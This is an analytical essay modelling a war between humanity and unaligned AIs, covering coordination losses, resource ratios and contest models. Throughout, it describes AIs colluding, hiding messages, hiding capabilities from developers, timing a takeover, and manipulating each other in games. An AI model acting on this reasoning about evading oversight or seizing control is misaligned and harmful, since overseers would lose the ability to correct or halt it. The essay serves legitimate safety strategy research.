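The ninth failure on Christiano's list is that unaligned AIs may coordinate better than humans. Their goals may be easy to state and reason about, so they could agree on an explicit compromise and act on it together. Humans who only want flexible influence have no such goal to write into an agreement and would need some way to govern what they produce jointly. The AIs might then form one very efficient coalition with 1% of resources, while humans fail to form 99 others that can compete with it.

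How hard it would be for humans to copy a unified AI coalition depends on the coalition's size. The United States and China each control far more than 1% of the world's resources, so either is large enough to match a coalition of that size, to the extent that a government can act as a unit. If the AIs controlled 30%, no single country would be large enough, and humans would need alliances that acted as cohesively as one decision-maker.

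Christiano doesn't expect the majority's division to be a big problem, because people already have reasonable ways to share power. They could hold a lottery that gives one participant control of everyone's resources, perhaps after bargaining over how the winner may use them. They could also fairly divide what a coalition produces, give members votes to block certain uses, or delegate decisions to parties they trust. He notes that many of these methods work better among people who have similar preferences or trust each other to behave decently.

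In theory, a lottery would remove both free-riding and the fight over the spoils, because it would leave only one owner. But a government fighting for survival is unlikely to stake its army on a 1 in 99 chance, and the losers would have to hand over their forces after the draw. Fair division is also doubtful, since in the experiments on alliances about a quarter of winning pairs fought over the prize even after most players had promised to split it. The Western Allies took more than three years to accept a supreme commander. These methods seem better suited to a slow competition for influence than to a sudden war.

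Dai answered that coordination and governance could both turn out to be hard, but didn't rule out Christiano's more hopeful view. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai also suggests that AIs might coordinate by merging into a single agent with their combined goals. An AI that lets humans shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't, so human control might prevent humans' AIs from copying this form of coordination.

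The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes rejects the assumption more firmly. He argues that humans would quarrel, follow laws and taboos that an unaligned AI could ignore, and lack a clear idea of their goals. He adds that such an AI could use pandemics or food shortages against humans, who have no equivalent weapon. In a poll attached to Christiano's post, Byrnes gave a 20% chance that the assumption is accurate enough to act on. The median of the 23 answers was 28%. The respondents were self-selected readers, so the poll mainly shows that people familiar with the idea tend to doubt it.

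Christiano also concludes that a large human coalition doesn't have to copy a minority, since a majority can simply stop it from doing harm. This brings back the free-riding that separate blocs avoided, because all of them benefit if a few do the work. But not all 99 blocs would need to act, since three acting as one would have the same threefold lead over their opponent as the nine countries have over the tenth. This would work only if the blocs recognised the threat in time and the opponent had no weapon that made numbers irrelevant.

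Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that humans with 99% of resources and aligned AI would probably keep their share if they avoided fighting each other. Shah was less sure how they would reach that position, and worried more about people failing to solve alignment, deploying unaligned AIs anyway and losing most of their resources to them. In that case, Taylor's theorem would guarantee the AIs a share if they acted as a coalition, but it would not guarantee humans any share.

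## How unified the AI side would be

Taylor's theorem would guarantee AIs a share only if they acted as a coalition. Most of the comparisons so far rest on the stronger assumption that humanity's opponent is a single actor, like the tenth country. A side made up of many AIs might be less united, and free-riding, quarrels over the spoils and bad timing could then weaken it too.

### Why AIs might act as one

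The simplest reason to expect a unified AI side is copying. A developer can run millions of copies of the same model, and Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect copies with identical goals to act as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. They add that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people) might draw investment away from rivals, leaving only one AI that mattered.

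AIs with different goals might also side with each other against humans. The essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* bases this claim mainly on the speed of negotiation. In its example, two colonial powers hate each other, and a local tribe offers to help one of them trap the other. That power meets its rival many times between its meetings with the tribe. It hints at the tribe's offer to win small concessions, the rival works out the plan and makes a better offer, and the two powers divide the tribe's land. AIs could bargain with each other far faster than with people, so if humans tried to play them off against each other, the AIs might make a deal at the humans' expense.

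The essay also describes more speculative mechanisms. Very good reasoners might think so much alike that each could predict the others and join a conspiracy without communicating. They might also hide messages in ordinary text or code. If they learned to specify their own values exactly, they could merge much as Dai suggested, by handing everything over to a jointly built successor once humans were out of the way. That would solve the alliance formation puzzle, because allies who trusted the successor would have no spoils to fight over. Humans who couldn't verify an AI's values couldn't safely join the deal, and the AIs would gain nothing by teaching them to verify those values, since adding another party would shrink everyone's share.

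Under Riker's size principle, an AI that wanted a large share of the winnings would leave out any AI it didn't need, just as a human would. In Gamson's theory, the two weaker of three players tend to ally against the strongest, so a weaker AI might side with humans against a dominant AI if humans were still strong enough to affect the outcome.

### Why they might not

Copies of one model can be given opposing aims, as when one guards a bank's network and another tests it by trying to break in. Copies with identical goals can also be rivals if each seeks resources for itself, just as two people are rivals if both want to be king. Developers also keep replacing their models, and an old version may see a new one with slightly different goals as a threat.

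AIs from different developers start with less in common. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario, begins with a four-way race in early 2027. Suppose four such AIs considered attacking humanity together. Each would benefit from the end of human control, even if it left the risks to the others. They would also have to settle who ruled afterwards, so each would have a reason to save strength for that dispute.

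A reader commented that the essay about alliances had colonial history backwards, because colonial powers mostly fought each other and local peoples took sides. The choice of side seems to have mattered, since the Cherokee did much better than the Pequot. The reader expected AIs that partly shared human values to ally with humanity, and the rest to form a counter-alliance out of necessity, as the Axis powers did. The essayist conceded that this was a stronger argument than the one the essay set out to refute, but asked how often colonised peoples ended up better off.

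AIs that refused to join the others would also change the resource ratio. Suppose the 30 units on the tenth country's side belong equally to four AIs. If one of them stays neutral, humanity's advantage rises from 3:1 to 4:1. If it joins the humans, the advantage rises to about 4.3:1.

Another commenter argued that engineers could prevent collusion by running AIs with no memory between requests and no computing time to spare. An AI that didn't know who had sent a request, or whether anyone was watching, would find it hard to conspire. But this protection increasingly limits what AIs can be used for, because many agents now work on one task for hours and need to remember what they have done.

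### How AI agents behave together

In experiments, AI agents cooperate much better when they can talk. Madmoun and Lahlou gave language-model agents a simple communication channel in a multiplayer game, and the cooperation rate rose from 0% to 96.7%. Human groups in weakest-link contests also cooperated very well once their members could talk, so this result alone doesn't suggest that AIs are unusually cohesive.

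AI models behave very differently when the rules reward betrayal. In January 2026, four leading models played 146 games of So Long Sucker, which four game theorists designed in 1950 so that nobody can win without betraying someone. Google's Gemini invented fake institutions to manipulate the other models and won 70% of the more complex games. When 605 people then played against AIs, the humans won 88.4% of the time. AIs that reliably united against the human would probably have done better, but because the game requires betrayal, it is weak evidence of how they would behave if the rules rewarded cooperation.

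METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (58%) had joined an unsanctioned joint effort. That share is high for something nobody had ordered them to do, but well below what would be expected of an army under orders. It can't be converted into a value of k without knowing how the agents' work combined. If their contributions added up, the effort drew on little more than half of the group's potential strength. If one agent's success was enough for all of them, 700 may have done as well as 1,200 would have.

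### Models of conflict between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, model the conflict as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each can attack, meaning that it tries to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other. For humans, an attack includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
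| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking gives each side a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, although both would prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that the two sides can trade. In their three-round example, a side gets 10 by attacking a peaceful opponent at the start and 12 from three rounds of honest trade. Peace then becomes an equilibrium, though mutual attack remains one.

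The paper treats humanity as one player for simplicity, as many models of war treat states, but it also describes a split within humanity. A company that shuts down a misaligned AI gets most of the benefit, while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone, so the company might shut the AI down when a united humanity would not.

Infighting after a victory could also change whether peace is an equilibrium. Suppose each side consists of two equal factions that would fight over anything they conquered. Under the lottery rule they would waste half of it, so a successful attack on a peaceful opponent would be worth 2,500, less than the 3,000 from peace. If each side still decided jointly whether to attack, peace would be an equilibrium even without trade. This would not hold if only the AIs were split, because a united humanity would still attack and the AIs would have to fight back.

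One extension of the game replaces humanity with the company that built the AI. While the AI depends on the company's hardware and staff, its payoff is 1,500 from a successful attack and 4,000 from peace, so peace can last. Once it can operate without them, a successful attack is worth 5,000, and both sides attack. This version still has only one AI and one human player, and leaves games with three or four players to later work.

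Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, also considers one AI and a unified human authority. The AI earns 1 unit of reward per period and values each period δ times as much as the one before. While humans are in control, they shut it down with probability h each period. Staying under control is therefore worth

1 / (1 − δ(1 − h))

The AI can instead seize control, which has a one-off cost of C and always succeeds. That is worth

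δ / (1 − δ) − C

If δ is 0.99 and h is 1%, staying is worth about 50 periods of reward and seizing control is worth 99 − C, so the AI attacks unless the cost C exceeds about 49.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the attempt can't fail. If failure meant being shut down, the AI would need at least a 51% chance of success to prefer attacking, even if attacking had no other downside. The model leaves out how well each side held together, which would partly determine that chance. For a world with several AIs, Saklakov only conjectures that a single AI with something to gain from seizing power could draw everyone into conflict. Human factions might also bid for an AI's support.

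Rivalry between AIs has a larger role in Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. Several equally strong AIs each dominate their own area, and no human government can punish them. But people can move their productive capacity to a rival's area, where they will lose less. An AI that takes everything gets S once and then only s per period, because people leave. If it takes a moderate amount T each period, they stay. It shows restraint when

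δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, if S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20, restraint is worthwhile whenever δ is at least 0.5, so even a fairly impatient AI would hold back.

Thompson treats humans as one player, but this matters less here than in the other models because people can leave without agreeing on a joint plan. The result depends on the AIs being disunited, since people would have nowhere better to go if the AIs colluded. Thompson argues that even a monopolist AI, if patient, would tax people instead of plundering them because it would live off what they produced. That argument fails if the AI has no use for human work. An AI cartel would also be hard to maintain, since any member could attract more people by taking slightly less from them.

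### Only the ratio of efficiencies matters

None of these models allows both sides to be divided, but a contest model can. Suppose humanity has H units of resources and a coordination efficiency of k₁, while the AIs have A units and an efficiency of k₂. Under the ratio form, humanity's odds of winning are

(k₁H)^m / (k₂A)^m = (R × k₁/k₂)^m

where R is H/A. Halving both efficiencies leaves the odds unchanged. An estimate of how badly humans would coordinate therefore can't settle the question without an estimate for the AIs. The product kR used in earlier sections is the special case in which k₂ is 1.

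In the free-riding model where the cost of the next unit doubles when effort doubles, a side with n equal members has an efficiency of 1/√n. For the nine countries, k₁ is one third. Their chance of winning with a threefold advantage in resources depends on who controls the other 30 units:

| AI side | k₂ | Humanity's effective lead | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One AI | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
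| Four equal AIs | 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| Nine equal AIs | 0.33 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 90% | 99% |

In the last row, humanity does as well as it would if both sides were perfectly united. The table's results can also be compared with the 51% chance of success that the AI in Saklakov's example would need before attacking. A single AI with an even chance would narrowly prefer to stay under human control. Four AIs with a combined 33% chance would have much less reason to attack, even before counting the risk that they fight over the gains.

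The result doesn't hold under Hirshleifer's difference form, where the chance of winning depends on the size of the lead. Equal disorder on both sides shrinks the lead and so helps the weaker side. With s at 0.04, a united side with 90 units beats a united side with 30 about 92% of the time. If both efficiencies fall to one third, the lead drops from 60 units to 20 and the larger side wins only 69% of the time.

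It also fails when the AIs need only one success. If four rival AIs each have an independent 10% chance of getting through a defence, there is a 34% chance that at least one succeeds, even if they never cooperate. Humans would benefit from the rivalry in that case only if the AIs got in each other's way or some of them helped with the defence.

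## How much coordination loss humanity could afford

The previous section's formula for humanity's odds can also be used to calculate how badly humans could coordinate and still have a given chance of winning. Every input is an assumption, so the results are not forecasts.

The values of k below apply to humanity's efficiency if the ratio form holds, humanity's strengths can be added together, both sides commit the same share of their resources, and the AI side acts as one. If the AIs are divided too, the values apply to humanity's efficiency divided by theirs.

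### The lowest affordable k

Humanity's odds of winning are (kR)^m. To win with probability p it needs odds of p/(1 − p), so the lowest affordable k is

k = (p/(1 − p))^(1/m) / R

For example, a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. At m = 2, those odds require a threefold effective lead, so if R is 99, k must be at least 3/99, or about 3%. The R of 99 comes from Christiano's illustration, in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources. If R is 10, the AIs control about 9%, and if R is 3, they control a quarter.

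| Target chance | m | R = 99 | R = 10 | R = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Any | 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 90% | 1 | 9% | 90% | Impossible |
| 90% | 2 | 3% | 30% | 100% |
| 90% | 4 | 2% | 17% | 58% |
| 99% | 1 | 100% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 99% | 2 | 10% | 99.5% | Impossible |
| 99% | 4 | 3% | 32% | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that even a perfectly united humanity would fall short. With a 99-fold lead, humans could waste nine tenths of their strength and still have at least a 90% chance of winning, provided m is 1 or more. But at m = 1, a 99% chance would require them to waste nothing, and that target doesn't seem unreasonable when losing is permanent. Some evidence on wars suggests a lower m. At m = 0.5, even a 90% chance would require a k of 82%.

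The record of interstate wars is compatible with any k from about 0.3 to 0.9. If R is 99, humanity has a 97% chance of winning at m = 1 even when k is 0.3. If R is 3, humanity is slightly behind when k is 0.3, but when k is 0.9 it has a 73% chance at m = 1 and a 98% chance at m = 4. Better estimates of k would therefore matter most when humanity's lead is small.

Those wars involved coalitions of a few states, and a coalition of about 200 could do much worse. In the free-riding model with 200 equal countries, k is 7% if the cost of the next unit of effort doubles when effort doubles, and 0.5% if every unit costs the same. If R is 99, humanity has a 7-to-1 lead in the first case but is outmatched 2 to 1 in the second.

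### Fighting one at a time

If the square law holds instead and the AI fights humanity's forces one after another, the earlier rule for divided forces implies that humanity wins when it is split into fewer than R² equal parts. That threshold is 9,801 parts when R is 99, 100 when R is 10 and nine when R is 3.

If humanity were divided into 200 equal countries and R were 99, the AI would destroy four of them and lose to the fifth. If R were 10, it would destroy all 200 and keep 71% of its strength. The AI would defeat all 200 countries if R were below about 14.

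Real countries are far from equal in strength, which reduces the coordination loss. According to SIPRI (2026), a research institute in Stockholm that tracks military budgets, the world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025. The United States accounted for $954 billion of this, China for about $336 billion and Russia for about $190 billion. If strength were proportional to spending, the world's armies fighting separately would have a k of about 0.36, roughly the same as eight equal armies. They would be level with the AI at an R of about 2.8.

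The square law makes this a pessimistic estimate of the harm from bad timing. But it also assumes that every country fights with all it has, so it is not a worst case overall.

### What R would measure

Estimates of R differ enormously depending on which resource we count.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute (the chips that train and run AI models) at the end of 2025. If all of that served a misaligned model and humans kept control of the rest, R would be between about 6 and 9. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers that add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. If new chips take three months to start working, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running worldwide, and R would be 1.6 if the models of all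 five developers sided together. If new chips take six months, the total was about 12 million and R would be about 1.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so its owners could in principle switch it off. Epoch AI finds that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025. A shutdown agreement could therefore cover most AI compute with few members, but each member would matter a great deal.

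Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. This gives an R of over 100 when compared with world output, but about 3 when compared with world military spending. The second comparison may be fairer for a war that starts without warning, because future harvests and buildings such as hotels cannot be used to fight it, although AI chips are not weapons either.

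R has no upper limit for weapons themselves, because AIs own none. R would become finite once an AI seized weapons, bought them or persuaded someone to use them on its behalf. This could happen quickly if the weapons depended on software the AI could break into.

Skilled labour is the hardest resource to count. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do. With about 3.6 billion workers in the world, R would be about 500. The 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to 300 million digital workers, which puts R between 12 and 9,000.

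The interval is so wide because there is no agreed way to convert a model's output into human work. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Dividing OpenAI's daily tokens by the number a person gets through while thinking gives 80 million workers. Dividing them by the number a model needs for a day's programming tasks gives between 2.4 and 24 million. An older method compares the chips' computing power with a human brain's and gives only 100,000.

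The count is even harder to make when AIs think faster than humans. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. If each copy counts as one worker, R would be 3,600. If each counts as 50 workers because of its speed, R would be 72, and it would fall to about 4 if the company used all its compute to run such copies.

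None of these measures is enough by itself, because the resources work together. An AI with most of the world's compute still needs electricity, repairs and some way to act in the physical world. If people supply all three, its compute is of little use in a war against them. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) therefore recommends tracking how much of what AI systems need still requires humans, as well as how capable the systems are.

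Humans and AIs would probably both have trouble estimating their chances of winning a war. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of victory. There has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from, and some weapons that kill people would do nothing to machines. This uncertainty could lead the two sides to disagree about who would win, which makes war more likely.

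### How long a lead would last

Humanity's lead of 99 to 1 may not last. If the AI's resources relative to humanity's double at a steady pace, the sides are level after log₂(kR) doublings. With an R of 99, that is 6.6 doublings if humanity is perfectly coordinated and 4.6 if k is 25%. Each halving of k makes the sides level one doubling sooner, whatever R is.

Humanity's chance of winning would fall below 90% much earlier. At m = 1, this happens after 3.5 doublings if k is 100% and after 1.5 if k is 25%.

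How long a doubling takes depends on how R is measured. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the top two AI companies quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, so their share doubles in 2.5 years. If an AI's relative resources doubled at that rate, a k of 25% would bring parity forward from 16.6 years to 11.6.

Measured in labour, humanity's lead would shrink faster, because the human workforce barely grows. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, or doubled every six months. At that pace, a 99-fold lead would last 3.3 years under full coordination and 2.3 years with a k of 25%. It would run out sooner if developers also learned to get more work from each chip. In the First World War, the Western Allies took longer than 3.3 years to accept a supreme commander.

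| Assumed doubling time | Parity if k = 100% | Parity if k = 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 years | 16.6 years | 11.6 years |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 2.3 years |

R starts much smaller for compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, the top two companies begin with 20% of total compute, reach 40% after two and a half years and have about 80% within five. If an AI controlled all of the two companies' compute, R would fall from 4 to 1.5 and then to about 0.25. R more than halves each time the companies' share doubles because everyone else's share also shrinks. With a k of 25%, the two sides would be level at the start.

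Steady doubling is doubtful. Once the leading companies use most of the world's AI compute, their use can't keep growing faster than the total. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require investment to more than double every year, which it thinks is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

### Why an AI might wait

An AI that expects to grow stronger has a reason to avoid open conflict while R is high. But *Can the AI afford to wait?* points out that while the AI waits, further training might change its goals, and its developers might replace it with a newer model. The AI would have to weigh these risks against its improving chances, so the first attempt to take over might come from a weaker AI than people expect.

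The contest model can put numbers on this trade-off. Assume that during each doubling there is a probability h that the AI loses its opportunity for good. Another short wait is worthwhile as long as it raises the AI's chance of success by a larger percentage than it lowers the chance of still being able to try. The AI therefore attacks when its own chance of winning reaches

a = 1 − ln(1/(1 − h)) / (m·ln 2)

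If h is 20%, the AI waits until its chance of winning reaches 68% with m = 1, or 84% with m = 2. If h is 50%, then with m = 1 it attacks at once, whatever its chances, and with m = 2 it waits until its chance of winning reaches 50%.

Humanity's coordination efficiency, k, doesn't appear in this formula. As long as the AI is waiting for a better moment, raising k postpones the attack without improving humanity's odds when it comes. The delay still helps, because it gives developers more chances to retrain or replace the AI. With R at 99, h at 20% and m at 1, the AI attacks after 7.7 doublings if k is 100% and after 5.7 if k is 25%. Its chance of ever taking over is 12% in the first case and 19% in the second.

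Humans may not wait either, because a side that expects to become weaker has a reason to fight while it is still ahead. Goldstein considers this one of the main ways humans and AIs could end up at war. In Saklakov's model, once an AI would gain from seizing control, the only equilibrium is for humans to try to shut it down and for it to try to take over.

If capable AIs expect this reaction, they have a reason to look weak. Mohseni models developers who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If highly capable AIs are not too common and hiding is easy enough, all of them hide their abilities, including those that share human goals. Tests then reveal nothing about capability when humans most need to know it. Governments could think R was 99 when it was much lower, and put off coordinating because they believed they had plenty of time.

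One reader of *Can the AI afford to wait?* doubted that takeover would be an AI's obvious choice. An AI weaker than the rest of the world combined could trade, seek legal rights or argue publicly for its goals, and its arguments might outlast it. Humans would then see that it was waiting and learn something about what it wanted.

### Which assumptions remove the slack fastest

An R of 99 leaves humanity a good deal of room to lose coordination in most of the first table's cases. The next table shows how much different changes would reduce humanity's effective lead, where a value below 1 means the AI is ahead.

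| Change to the assumptions | Lead if k = 100% | Lead if k = 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99 | 25 |
| A third of humanity's resources stay neutral | 66 | 17 |
| AI's units are ten times as effective, square law | 31 | 7.8 |
| AI's units are ten times as effective, linear law | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| Humanity commits 2.5% of its resources, the AI all of its own | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| A third of humanity's resources switch sides | 1.9 | 0.5 |
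| The AI attacks one of 200 equally guarded points | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Humanity loses its margin fastest in the case in the last row. If 200 countries each guard one data centre and the AI can gain a refuge by taking any of them, each country has about half a unit against the AI's one. To have a 90% chance of holding whichever point the AI attacked at m = 2, humanity would need an R of 600. A shared reserve would require far smaller forces. If a tenth of humanity's forces could reach any of the 200 points in time, they would outnumber the AI's there by about 10 to 1. The earlier example of 200 borders shows the same weakness when failures happen by chance.

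Separate deals do little harm if members only drop out, but much more if members change sides, because each defection then weakens humanity and strengthens the AI. With a k of 25%, the sides are level once 19% of humanity's resources have switched, assuming the defectors fight for the AI at full efficiency. The US accounts for roughly a third of world military spending, so a single defection could be enough to close the gap.

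The AI may also have to give up little in such deals. Mohseni considers an AI that needs a supply it can buy from any of several identical human groups. The groups undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the supply. A coalition that controlled the whole supply could hold out for more, so an agreement among the few companies that own most AI compute might be worth more than its small membership suggests.

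The row for unequal commitment is a simple way to represent a surprise attack. SIPRI puts military spending at 2.5% of world output. If an AI with 1% of the world's resources committed all of them to an attack before anyone could mobilise, it would face a force only two and a half times as large as its own. Russia spent 7.5% of its output on its military in 2025, during a major war, and if all of humanity spent at that rate, its lead would be 7.4 to 1. A few months' warning could therefore help more than a large improvement in k. A first strike that destroyed power grids or command systems would reduce humanity's lead further.

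Even with plenty of warning, a united humanity might hold back resources if it thought it was facing a limited dispute. Suppose that in Hirshleifer's paradox-of-power model, humanity has 99 units of resources, the AI has 1, and m = 1. The AI commits its whole unit to fighting, while a single commander for humanity does best by committing only 9, which gets humanity 90% of the remaining output.

Improving the quality of an AI's units removes the slack more slowly, at least at first. Under the square law, Kress and colleagues' condition for beating all the others combined implies that an AI outnumbered 99 to 1 would need units 9,801 times as effective as humanity's, or about 610 times if k were 25%. Under the linear law, it would need units 99 times as effective, or about 25 times if k were 25%. Nobody knows which law better describes hacking or persuasion. But quality has no natural ceiling,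 whereas an AI can't win over more than all of humanity's allies.

With a k of 25%, humanity is still ahead by 2.5 to 1 if its opponent has tenfold quality under the linear law, or if humanity commits only 10% of its resources. If both are true, humanity is behind by 4 to 1.

### When a contest model misleads

A contest model assumes that the sides fight over everything, which may be wrong even if their goals conflict. Thompson considers an AI so strong that humans can't punish or escape it, and that has only one chance to take what they have. People can still refuse to produce more than they need to live on. The AI then has little to steal and may do better by paying in advance for goods that don't yet exist. For example, if trade is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 40, it will pay in advance as long as it values goods delivered later at least 80% as much as goods delivered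 now.

This defence requires no joint command, because anyone who produced a surplus alone would lose it. A low k would then matter much less than the tables suggest. But the defence depends on humans producing something that the AI can't make more cheaply itself.

Peace may also leave people badly off. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about humans gives them only what their leverage can secure. Their leverage is the share of its output the AI would lose without their help, plus the share they could destroy if talks failed. Suppose people need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and the AI could produce 90% as much without them. They would need to be able to destroy more than another tenth of its output. As the AI becomes more productive, the same amount of damage becomes a smaller share of its output.

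The ability to do damage depends on coordination, so R and k can matter even if nobody fights. Goldstein's paper uses a standard bargaining model in which each side compares a settlement with what it could expect from war. Suppose R is 10, m is 1 and a war would destroy a fifth of everything. If k is 100%, the AI has a 9% chance of winning and will accept any settlement that gives it at least 7% of the total. If k is 25%, its chance rises to 29%, and humanity would have to concede at least 23% to avoid a war.

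The estimates are also imprecise. At R = 99, the k that humanity needs for a 99% chance of winning falls from 100% to 10% when m rises from 1 to 2, and no evidence settles which value of m is right for a war against an AI. R itself ranges from about 1 to several thousand, depending on what we count. The models are more useful for comparing remedies. Under most of the assumptions here, halving the number of points that humanity must hold, doubling its k and delaying the AI by one doubling would each help humanity about equally.

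This analysis applies only while the AI is close enough to human strength for resistance to cause it some loss. Goldstein leaves out systems dramatically stronger than humans, because strategic models of conflict don't apply when the fight is as one-sided as a person stepping on an ant-hill. Against an AI that strong, even a k of 100% would not be enough.
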